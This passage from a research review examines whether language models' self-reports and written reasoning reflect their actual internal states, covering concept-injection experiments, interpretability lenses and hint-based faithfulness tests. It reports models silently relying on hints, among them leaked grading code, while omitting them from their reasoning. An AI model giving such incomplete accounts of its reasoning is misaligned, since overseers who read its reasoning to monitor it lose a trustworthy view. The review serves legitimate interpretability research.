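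On school mathematics problems, the removal hurt the model's performance much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps held the intermediate results that the model would otherwise have kept in the J-space.

The results only partly fit a division between reasoning and routine tasks. Performance fell sharply on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions that often require only a single fact, but held up on multiple-choice questions, which also test knowledge. Most of the tasks where performance fell require the model to answer in its own words, and most of those where it held up require the model to choose, judge or copy. J-lens vectors are defined by their effect on words, including words the model may say later. Removing them could therefore have hurt some tasks by making the right words harder to produce,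 even though likely next tokens were exempt.

This doubt applies less to the two-step questions, because swapping particular J-space states had already redirected the model's answers to them. Beyond that, the broad removal mainly shows that a model can lose much of the J-space and still handle a great deal of language.

The removal also changed how models describe experience. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to narrate its stream of consciousness, it normally used the language of feeling and sensation. After a lighter removal, it still wrote fluently but sounded detached and mechanical. Its description of someone opening a letter from a person they had not heard from in years changed in the same way. The J-space therefore supports language about experience in general, so the result gives no special reason to treat the model's descriptions of itself as reports of its internal state.

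### What a lens made of words can miss

The lens selects states by their effect on words, so a link between those states and what the model says partly results from the selection method, as Gurnee and colleagues accept. This makes the 59% success rate in the naming test less surprising, but the contrast with 5% still shows that the rest of a concept's representation contributes little to reports.

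The same objection is weaker against the reasoning results. "Spider" was not the model's answer, and the lens's definition does not require the layers that retrieve the number of legs to use the "spider" direction. But the definition favours states with large effects on later layers. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, argue in their commentary that such states might have little else in common. Some could be used for arithmetic and others for creative writing, through separate mechanisms. They consider the evidence for a privileged set of states strong but want more evidence that these states form one connected system.

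A network's reports can be trustworthy even without a single system behind all its speech and reasoning. If the states it uses for arithmetic are also available for speech, its reports about arithmetic can be grounded in those states, regardless of how it does creative writing. But if it uses many separate mechanisms, a successful test on arithmetic gives little reason to trust its reports about anything else.

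The lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, shows up as two words. Nanda adds that many models split numbers into single digits, so there may be no single token for twenty-two even if the model represents it as one concept. This mismatch may explain some of the failed swaps. A word's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. The lens also shows almost nothing readable in the early layers. Those layers may contain nothing the model could report, or they may contain reportable content in a form the lens can't decode.

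Even a complete list of concepts would not explain a model's reasoning. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are connected. If a loan model's J-space held "debt", "postcode" and "reject", the model could have rejected the applicant because of either the debt or the postcode. To find out which, someone would still have to swap each of those concepts for another and see whether the decision changed.

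The J-space's small share of the variance is a weaker objection than it seems, because variance measures how large a pattern is, not how much later layers use it. The swaps show that a small part can matter more than a large one. When the researchers broke activations down into features, the ones outside the J-space mostly concerned syntax and other bookkeeping. But the vectors from the naming test represented whole concepts, and more than 90% of their variance also lay outside the J-space. Some of that remainder may have effects that nobody has tested.

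Dehaene and Naccache raise further doubts about the comparison with a human workspace. In people, a perception near the threshold of awareness tends either to enter the workspace fully or to stay out, and they saw no clear sign of this in the model. They also note that 25 active concepts is far more than the three or four items people usually hold in working memory, and that a language model lacks the loops that sustain activity in the brain.

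Gurnee and colleagues added experiments in response to the first two points. When they blended the input for two country names, the early layers changed gradually with the blend, while the middle layers settled on one country or the other. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at a time, and only one or two at any one layer. So the figure of 25 seems to include many related words for a few ideas. Dehaene and Naccache accept that these findings point to a limited capacity, but say it is still unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

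Their suggestions also led to a test of whether a model can avoid a word. The researchers gave the model a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, which implies France without naming it. They told the model to name the country in some trials and a different country in others. Removing the J-lens vector for France from the earlier workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but when told to name a different country, it said "France" about five times as often. Removing the vector from later layers made it less likely to say "France" under either instruction. So even within the J-space, the state that controls a choice can differ from the state that produces the word.

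Dehaene and Naccache want similar tests of whether the J-space encodes confidence, errors and the limits of what the model knows. These tests matter for self-reports because a state that encodes "spider" may not encode how sure the model is that the animal is a spider. The tests don't depend on whether the model has subjective experience, which Gurnee and colleagues leave open.

### Tests outside Anthropic

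Part of the finding has a precedent, which Gurnee and colleagues cite. Li and others used the logit lens to find the middle step of two-step questions and redirected answers by editing that step. But the more specific claims about the J-space need tests on models that Anthropic did not build.

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model with public weights. They used 25 prompts instead of 1,000, a choice supported by Anthropic's finding that even ten prompts give nearly as good a lens. Swapping J-lens vectors had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. They also used the lens to find intermediate concepts in tasks involving several languages, and editing those concepts changed the answers.

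The result for two-step questions was much less clear. Swapping the middle step had some effect, but swapping the final answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris lie close together in the model's activations. Swapping "France" could then work partly because it also roughly swaps "Paris". In Claude, the difference in depth counted against this explanation. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed altogether, which Nanda attributes to a weaker model or possible mistakes in the experiment.

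Nanda is nevertheless convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, and he considers the J-space a useful approximation to it. The evidence from Claude supports him. The Qwen results partly support a link between the lens and both speech and reasoning across languages, but they don't yet confirm the most important claim, that a model uses a speakable middle step before it has the answer.

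To test that claim properly, researchers would need to repeat the two-step experiments on several developers' models, using questions whose middle step reveals little about the answer. They would also need to predict which tasks depend on the J-space before running the swaps. Gurnee and colleagues can describe the tasks that do and don't depend on it, but they cannot yet reliably predict whether a new task will.

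Even then, the experiments would mostly test what a model can name, not whether its explanation of a decision is true. To test the explanation, researchers could have a model decide on a loan and then explain the decision, while they separately change the J-space part of its representation of the applicant's debts and the remainder of that representation. If changing the J-space part altered both the decision and the stated reason, both would depend on the same state. If it altered only the reason, the explanation would depend on a state that did not affect the decision. If changing the remainder while holding the J-space fixed throughout altered the decision but not the reason, the decision would depend on information that was unavailable to the explanation.

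## Are answers about inner states caused by those states?

Gurnee and colleagues showed that a model could name an injected thought, but not that it would have noticed one. In an older experiment, Lindsey tested whether nine Claude models would notice injected thoughts. Much of the evidence on whether self-reports are grounded in internal states comes from attempts to repeat that experiment, explain its results or make it fail.

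### Planting a concept

The method is called concept injection and has four steps.

1. Lindsey computes a vector for a word such as "bread" at one layer, by the same subtraction that Gurnee and colleagues used: the activations for that word minus the average for 100 others. This removes what all the prompts share and leaves mostly what is particular to bread.
2. In a new conversation, he multiplies this vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations at the same layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply.
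3. The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model and will do so on half the trials. It asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. Another model grades the reply.

In symbols, with $a_c$ for the activations recorded for concept $c$, $a_b$ for those of the other words, and $\alpha$ for the strength:

$$v_c = a_c - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{b=1}^{100} a_b, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v_c$$

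Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent, claimed to detect a thought and named the right concept. The claim also had to come before any mention of the concept, so that the model could not infer the injection from its own text.

This score combines two abilities that later studies measure separately. Detection is reporting that a thought is present, and identification is reporting what it is about. A model that replies "Yes, it's about apples" when the injected vector was for bread has detected the injection without identifying it. A detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate, which is how often the model reports a thought when none was injected.

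At the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 correctly named the injected thought on about 20% of trials. The standard Claude models produced no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey ran 50 trials at each setting, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 33%, and choosing the best setting afterwards slightly inflates the estimate. Still, the text was the same with and without an injection, so the models must have used information from somewhere else when they named the right thought.

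The size of the disturbance alone does not explain the result. Random vectors had to be much larger than concept vectors for Opus 4.1 to detect them, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials. The model did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

The model also needed to be told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept as a thought of its own.

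### Did you mean to say that?

Lindsey's other main test concerns prefilling, a feature of some systems that lets users write the beginning of a model's reply and have the model continue it. Without any injection, models are fairly good at disowning prefilled words.

Lindsey showed the model a sentence such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall" and asked which word came to mind. He then prefilled an unrelated word as its answer, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said it was an accident. But when he added the vector for "bread" to the activations for the earlier sentence, the model more often claimed it had meant the word. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest change. Adding the vector after the prefilled answer did not have a similar effect.

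The text of the conversation was the same with and without the injection, so the model's answer must have depended partly on activations from before the word appeared. The answer was therefore grounded in an earlier state, though an artificial one. It was arguably also accurate, because Lindsey had recorded the injected vector when the model was about to talk about bread, so the vector is something like an intention to say the word.

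After accepting the word, the model made up a reason why bread had come to mind. People in the choice blindness experiments similarly made up reasons for choosing photographs they had not chosen. One reply can evidently contain both a grounded claim about a state and a post-hoc rationalisation of it.

In this test, injection worked best at a layer just over halfway through the network and had no effect at the layer that was best for noticing injected thoughts. Lindsey concludes that models have several narrow mechanisms for reporting on themselves, so success on one kind of question is weak evidence of success on another.

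### A push towards "yes"

To check whether injection makes a model more likely to say "yes" to any question, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model did not say "yes" more often.

Those questions are so easy that a moderate push might not change the answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more sensitive check by Victor Godet, who looked at the scores a smaller model gave to "yes" and "no". Injection shifted them about as much for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as for the question about injected thoughts. But Godet later found that a model could still detect injections better than chance in a task with no "yes" or "no" in it.

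Lederman and Mahowald (2026) ran the most thorough controls, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent replies, the detection rate ranged from 4% to 54% in Qwen and from 4% to 32% in Llama, depending on the layer. Neither model produced a false positive, though there were only 30 trials without an injection for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

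Lederman and Mahowald then asked Qwen questions much closer to the original. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself, so a "yes" at those layers is useless as a self-report. They interpreted this control differently in an earlier version of the paper and now consider that analysis incomplete.

At some earlier layers, Qwen did say "yes" more often about itself. But with a strong injection at one of these layers, it also claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were below the rate for the real question, so a push towards "yes" explains only part of the effect at these layers.

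### A default "no"

Macar and colleagues examined a model's internals to find out how it produces the "yes". They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and 500 concepts. At their usual setting, the model detected about 39% of injections and produced no false positives.

For pairs of easily detected concepts, Macar and colleagues injected the difference between the two concepts' vectors, and then the same difference reversed. The model detected both in 23% of pairs, which could not happen if the vectors worked by pushing the model in a single "yes" direction.

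The explanation involves two groups of features. Those in the later group, called gates, push the model to answer "no". Gates are most active when no vector is injected, and they become inactive when one is injected in either direction. A single feature can't do this directly, because it computes a weighted sum and applies a threshold. As the injection strength $\alpha$ goes from negative to positive, that sum can only rise or only fall, but a gate's activity has to peak at zero.

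An earlier group, the evidence carriers, solves this problem. In a simplified version, one carrier responds to the vector and another to its opposite, and both suppress the gate:

$$e_+ = \max(0, \alpha), \qquad e_- = \max(0, -\alpha), \qquad g = \max(0,\; b - e_+ - e_-)$$

If $b$ is 3, the gate's activity $g$ is 3 with no injection, 1 at an injection strength of 2 or −2, and 0 at 4 or −4. The real network has hundreds of thousands of candidate carriers. Some are tied to a subject, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", and others respond to interjections and informal phrases.

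Interventions support this account. When Macar and colleagues removed the carriers for the most important gate, its activity roughly doubled. When they reset the leading gates to their normal levels during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also measured how often the model could name the concept when its reply was started with a claim of detection, and this fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection and identification therefore rely on largely different parts of the network.

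The default "no" comes from training. Before any training as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect a thought on about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues found the stage at which this changes using OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published copies of the model from each stage of training. In one stage, the model learns to imitate good replies. In the next, direct preference optimisation, it is trained on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. Macar and colleagues also trained copies of the model from the end of the imitation stage in different ways.

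| Further training after the imitation stage | Detection rate minus false-positive rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Imitation of the better replies only | −13.5 |
| Pairs, with the better reply marked correctly | +14.4 |
| Pairs, with the labels shuffled | +0.6 |
| Pairs, with the labels reversed | −21.8 |

Only training on correctly labelled comparisons produced a model that claimed to detect an injected thought more often when there was one. The subject of the comparisons hardly mattered, and Macar and colleagues don't know why comparisons have this effect. The result is a problem for the simplest form of the imitation argument, in which a model learns to talk about itself by copying people who do, because copying good replies was not enough to make OLMo's claims depend on whether a thought had been injected.

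Training can also hide what a model detects. Developers teach models to refuse some requests, and many models learn to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection at a lower strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose only from 0% to 7.3%. Lederman and Mahowald found similar evidence in their models. On trials where the model answered "no", the middle layers often favoured "yes" far more than they did without an injection, and the last layers reversed this.

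A "no" is therefore much weaker evidence than a "yes". Suppose half of all trials contain an injection and a model detects 39% of them with no false positives. A "yes" then makes an injection certain, while a "no" lowers its probability only from 50% to 38%.

### Mostly apples

Lederman and Mahowald's models were much worse at identifying the injected concept. At every layer, at most 14% of coherent replies named the right one. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both Qwen (75% of its wrong guesses) and Llama (21%). Wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts, even excluding Qwen's "apple" guesses.

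They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guess. If a model names the right concept, it does so because the injected vector is still pushing it to talk about that concept. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which the signal that something has happened is real but the person makes up the content afterwards.

Three further experiments support them:

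- They replaced the model's "Ok" earlier in the conversation with the concept word. This helped it identify the injected concept more than it helped it detect the injection, at every layer.
- They stopped injecting at the end of the prompt. Qwen's detection rate barely changed, but with injections in the middle and later layers, it mentioned the right concept much less often.
- They counted the words before each guess. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, and right ones after 15 to 43, depending on the layer.

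The evidence is weaker for injections in earlier layers, including the layer where Qwen detected injections best. Stopping these injections made no clear difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept, so some information about the concept must have survived in the activations from the prompt. Pearson-Vogel and others, whose work Lederman and Mahowald discuss, also found that such information persists. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a lasting effect need not be available to whatever detects the injection. That is fair, but their results still don't rule out some access to content.

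It is also unclear how far the finding applies to other models. Lindsey's 20% success rate for Opus counted only trials in which it named the right concept, and Sonnet 4.5 named most of the concepts that Gurnee and colleagues injected into its J-space. Lederman and Mahowald would attribute these successes to the injection's continuing push, and neither experiment excludes that. But for someone who wants to rely on a report, how the model produced it matters less than how often such reports are wrong. If the open models are typical, a model's report that "something is off" deserves more trust than a report that names the concept, such as "I'm thinking about apples".

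### Obsession by instruction

Singh and colleagues asked whether a model that detects altered activations is reporting on its internal state at all. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model could get every trial right by responding to anything unusual.

A condition called "gaslight" separated the two. Before giving the usual explanation of the experiment, the experimenters told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. They left the activations unchanged, so the correct answer was that no concept had been injected.

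Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B passed the ordinary test, with a fair number of detections and very few false positives, but both also frequently reported an injected thought in the gaslight condition. When Singh and colleagues added a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and leaned towards reporting an injection, while Qwen3 mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B largely passed the ordinary test but failed the three-answer test. Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an intervention under any condition.

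In the models' defence, the instruction may have worked. A model told to be obsessed with bread may really represent bread strongly, and if it can only answer "injected thought" or "nothing", the first is closer to the truth. This doesn't excuse the errors made once the third answer was available, but it suggests that the models were wrong about where the state came from and not necessarily about the state itself. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could genuinely monitor its states without knowing their origin. They claim only that passing Lindsey's test doesn't show introspection, not that these models lack it.

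A false-positive rate of zero on plain prompts does not carry over to odd prompts, which people outside laboratories often write. If an operator asked one of these models whether someone had tampered with it, a strange instruction from a user could cause a false alarm.

### Ten places to look

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, from September 2026, uses a harder task to answer some of these objections. The prompt contains ten labelled tokens. The researchers add a concept vector at one of them or at none, and the model has to give that token's label or answer "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't use clues from text it has already written, and no second model has to grade the answer.

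The three small models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, chose the right one of ten positions in 44% to 66% of injected trials, averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens. Uniform guessing would give 10%, and injecting random vectors of the same size left accuracy below that. A general push towards "yes" would not help a model choose the right position.

These figures overstate the models' ability, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in a preliminary round. The models were also less reliable when there was nothing to find. On average they correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of those trials, but the Llama model did so in only 13% with one set of shuffled labels.

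Two groups of attention heads produced the answer. Resetting 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers to their normal outputs made the model answer "none" more often, even when a vector was present. The other group is one or two "router" heads in a later layer. The researchers then combined gate outputs from a run with an injection at one position with router outputs from a run with an injection at another. The model named the position from the router run in about 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the gate run in 3% to 5%. So the gate heads mainly control whether the model reports a change, and the router heads mainly control where it says the change is.

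Macar and colleagues had found that detection depended mostly on the perceptron layers and that no single attention head mattered much. The two accounts may be compatible. Reporting a position requires moving information between tokens, which attention heads do, and a group of 32 heads can matter even if no single head does. Both studies find that deciding whether to report something is largely separate from deciding what to report.

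The study replies to Singh and colleagues that anomaly detection is not an alternative to introspection. If the text stays the same, the internal change causes the report, and the report is not just the injected concept showing up in the answer, then detecting the anomaly is a form of access to an internal state. This is a reasonable use of the word "introspection", but it doesn't solve the problem of false alarms from strange prompts. The closest control in the study replaced the labelled tokens with the concept words, and the models seldom pointed to them, but a stray noun in a list is much less strange than an order to be obsessed with it.

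### Asking a model how happy it is

In all these experiments, the researchers created the state they asked about. Conversations also produce states, and researchers sometimes ask models to rate those states. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) checked models' ratings of their own happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness. They used eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and 100 ten-turn conversations for each.

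The experiment needed a measure of each state that didn't depend on the rating. For happiness, the model answered neutral questions, first when instructed to be happy and then when instructed to be sad. The difference between the average activations under the two instructions gave a direction, called a probe, and an activation's score is how far it lies along that direction. When the happiness direction was added to a model's activations, a separate judge model rated its replies as happier. The probes for the other states passed the same test.

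After each turn, they asked for a rating from 0 to 9 on a separate branch of the conversation, so that later turns contained no trace of the question. They computed the rating $r$ from the probability $p(k)$ that the model gave to each digit $k$:

$$r = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k\,p(k)$$

The ratings were only weakly related to the probe scores from just before the question. Over a typical conversation, the probe scores for happiness, interest and focus fell while the ratings of those states rose. Within turns, happiness was the only state whose rating and score were positively related in all eight models. Even for the pairs of model and state with a clear positive relation, the score explained only 2% of the variation in the ratings.

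The relation was stronger at the token where the model began its answer. In the combinations with a clear positive relation, the score at that token explained about 14% of the variation. The question had also shifted the score, typically by 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same point after the user's real next message. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as much, so the mention of feelings was not the cause.

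The ratings still depended partly on the models' internal states. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed the activations along the probe while asking, the rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. The average difference between pushing down and pushing up was about 1 to 2 points. Despite this causal influence, the ratings measured the states poorly. The rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the probes for the other three states in only 9 of the 32 combinations. It also changed little when they asked about the user's feelings instead of the model's. Larger models did no better, though all eight are small by current standards.

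Martorell and Bianchi conclude that the question displaces the state. The earlier state still exists, because later tokens can't alter activations the network has already computed, but the state at the point where the answer starts is different. A model could in principle answer by using the earlier activations, as Claude seems to do when someone asks whether it meant to say "bread". Judging by the ratings, these smaller models mostly did not.

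The probe's reading may shift because the model is about to print a single digit instead of a paragraph, not because its mood has changed. If so, the probe is a less pure measure of happiness than its name suggests, and some of the mismatch comes from the probe. Either way, the number a model gives is a poor guide to its state before the question. The experiment also bears on Szeider's distress ratings, which fell after a reset button that did nothing. A rating can respond both to the model's activations and to the wording of the prompt.

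### From planted concepts to ordinary reports

Injection experiments establish that some answers about inner states depend on those states, but it is much less certain that ordinary answers do. The injected vectors are often abnormally strong, and much of what researchers have found may be a detector for abnormality. Such a detector would not respond to a normal plan or judgement, even an important one. Researchers also usually prompt the models to look for an intrusion. Both Lindsey and Macar et al. warn that the setting is artificial and that the mechanisms may not extend beyond it.

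The prefilling experiment is the best reason for optimism that models' answers about their inner states are caused by those states. Models disavow words that someone else has inserted into their responses, even when no concept has been injected, and Lindsey's intervention suggests that they do so partly by using their earlier activations. Models never encounter concept injection in training, so whatever detects it must have developed for some other purpose, though nobody has yet shown what that purpose is.

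To settle the matter, researchers would have to replace one normal state with another, so that there is nothing unusual to detect. They could do this with rhyming couplets, such as the one for which Claude 3.5 Haiku considered both "rabbit" and "habit". They would collect many couplets with two good rhymes and find which word the model is planning in each. In half of them, they would replace that plan with a plan for the other word, at its normal strength and only at the line break. They would then continue each run in two separate branches. In one, the model would write the next line, which would show whether the replacement had worked. In the other, they would ask the model which word it had been planning.

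Researchers could ask the model whether its planned word names an animal. Asking for the word would not be enough, because a plan to write "habit" might make the model say "habit" whatever the question was. The text of the couplet wouldn't reveal the answer, because both the original word and its replacement fit. After the swap, "yes" should be the right answer for half the couplets, so that a push towards "yes" could not produce a good score.

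If the answers followed the swapped plan nearly as often as the written lines did, reports of ordinary plans would be grounded, at least in that model. If they followed the original plan, the model would be either reading another copy of that plan or working out its likely choice again from the text. If they were no better than chance while the same model still detected strong injections, the injection results would be weak evidence about the reports people ask for.

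## Does reasoning written before an answer show how it was reached?

Reasoning written before an answer can affect the answer, unlike an explanation given afterwards. A person who reads that reasoning may therefore be reading part of the computation and not only a description of it. This depends on how much of the computation the network can do only by writing out intermediate steps.

### How far a network can get without writing

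Information can pass from one token position to later ones in two ways. The network can write a token, which it then processes from the first layer upwards. Its attention layers can also copy activations from the earlier position, but these only move up. What the network computed at layer 20 can affect layer 21 and above at later positions, but nothing lower. Without a written token in between, an activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ can influence a different one at layer $\ell'$ and position $t'$ only if

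$$\ell' > \ell \quad\text{and}\quad t' \ge t$$

A chain of unwritten steps can't be longer than the number of layers, however long the text is, because only a written token can take a result back to the bottom of the network. Suppose a network has 60 layers and, to simplify, each step of a calculation takes one layer. If a calculation has 200 steps, each needing the result of the one before, its intermediate results have to pass through the written text at least three times.

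A network can do shorter calculations without writing them down. Unwritten information can also shape the written reasoning, since the network computes every token from its activations. The model that prefers whichever job applicant is listed second might praise that applicant's experience, then choose the applicant because of that praise. The text would not show that the order of the applicants had prompted the praise.

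A real bottleneck ensures that the written tokens carry the information behind the answer, but a reader may still be unable to find it there. Concept bottleneck models had the same problem when their scores for two named concepts also encoded a third.

### Biased examples and interrupted reasoning

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts. According to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*, they arranged the answers to worked examples in a positional pattern or attributed an answer to an authority. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* adds that the models also justified answers biased against certain demographic groups without mentioning the bias.

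The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* treats Turpin and colleagues' experiment as a test of whether the question affects the answer only through the reasoning. The experiment did show that readers of the reasoning can miss an important influence on the answer. But the reasoning also changed when it justified a different answer, so the cue could have affected the answer through the reasoning, by another route, or both.

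In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the reasoning directly. They used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they collected 100 samples of reasoning, which averaged four sentences. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer. In another, they replaced a sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there.

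One question said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's written reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer to this question depended on what it had written.

The table gives results for five of the eight sets. Each score is the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers intervened.

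| Questions | Reasoning cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

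The model's answers depended heavily on its reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. This dependence did not match how much the reasoning improved accuracy. Reasoning barely improved accuracy on the logic questions, but the answers there depended on it more than in any other set except algebra.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. This did not improve accuracy over answering without reasoning, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come merely from the extra computation that a longer text allows. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, which suggests that the benefit didn't depend on information hidden in the phrasing.

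They used a simpler measure, how often a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, and found that larger models relied less on their reasoning for most tasks. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found a similar trend in other model families under some conditions, but doubt that this measure captures faithfulness. A weak model that nearly always picks option A will give the same answer with or without reasoning. To correct for this, they divided the measure by how often a model picked the same letter after they shuffled the options. The corrected measure closely tracked accuracy ($R^2 = 0.74$).

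A model that can answer a question without reasoning will usually reach the same answer after reasoning. The score shows that the model didn't need the reasoning, but not that the reasoning was false. Lanham and colleagues say that reasoning written after the model has settled on a conclusion can still be faithful.

### Hints that models use without mentioning

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning before they answer. The researchers asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint toward a particular option. If the hint made a model switch to that option, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

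There were six kinds of hint:

- the user's own opinion
- an answer that the model had supposedly given earlier
- a black square next to the suggested option
- data about the question that included an answer
- leaked code for grading the answer
- a message giving the answer and saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system

According to Young, Claude acknowledged 25% of the hints it had used, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a lack of space doesn't obviously explain the omissions.

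Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and more explicit hints. The models switched to the suggested wrong answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of it.

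These rates depend heavily on the judging method. Young's second method searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models. For hints that cited a Stanford professor, it gave a rate of 97.3%, compared with 53.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. The phrase search counted any mention of the professor's opinion, while Claude checked for signs that the answer depended on it.

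The most recent comparison, Redwood Research's *Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work*, covers thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6. Anthropic had stopped relying on hint tests because, it said, its newer models rarely used the hints. Redwood found that every Claude model still followed some hints, though newer ones did so less often than older ones.

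Redwood's most consistent finding is that models acknowledge a hint more often when it is wrong. All thirty models showed this difference, with a median of 34 percentage points. Part of the difference comes from the study's design, which counted a correct hint only if the model had first got the question wrong. Models sometimes get such questions right on a second try without help. When Redwood removed questions that a model could solve within five tries, the difference fell to 19 points but remained in every model. Young cites a similar result from Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

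A wrong hint may be easier to acknowledge because the model has little else to support the answer. With a correct hint, the model can find a sound argument for the same option, and it may be unclear even in principle whether it relied on the hint or the argument. In one of Redwood's examples, DeepSeek-R1 had to say whether a buyer could rely on a spoken price that differed from the written contract. It worked through the relevant legal rule, chose an option, and noted that the data attached to the question confirmed it. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that the reasoning did not depend on the hint, while Claude 3 Opus judged that it did.

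Redwood could not reproduce Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek-R1. It measured a far higher rate of acknowledging hints than Anthropic had when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, but a rate close to Anthropic's when Claude 3 Opus was. Young found that the same model acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. The 2025 percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often models leave out a hint, although all three studies found that they often do.

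Redwood found that the GPT-5.6 versions, which are among the newest models, followed wrong hints unusually often and rarely mentioned them, whereas GPT-5 had been fairly open about them. However, OpenAI and Google show outsiders only a summary of their models' reasoning, as does Anthropic for its latest models, and a summary may omit a hint that the full reasoning mentions. A person designed Redwood's experiments and an automated system ran them. The person who wrote them up estimated about an 85% chance that all the basic conclusions are right.

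Developers could measure faithfulness better than outsiders, because they have the full reasoning. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI publish some tests of it but use different methods, and no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set.

Most users don't see all of the reasoning. Young found hint-related words in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress mentions of the hint, but a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, someone who reads only the reply usually won't find out about the hint.

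### When the model has to write it out

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation of a model. Bengio co-wrote the paper, so his hope that networks would put their high-level states into words does not mean he accepts whatever a language model writes. Barez and colleagues also found that many researchers treat written reasoning as a way to interpret models, as 16 of 42 papers on medical AI did.

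The main reply is that hint tests use the wrong kind of task. A hint such as "the answer is A" is so simple that the model can use it without writing anything down. If a task is too long to do without writing, the model has to write out at least some of the steps, and a reader can follow them.

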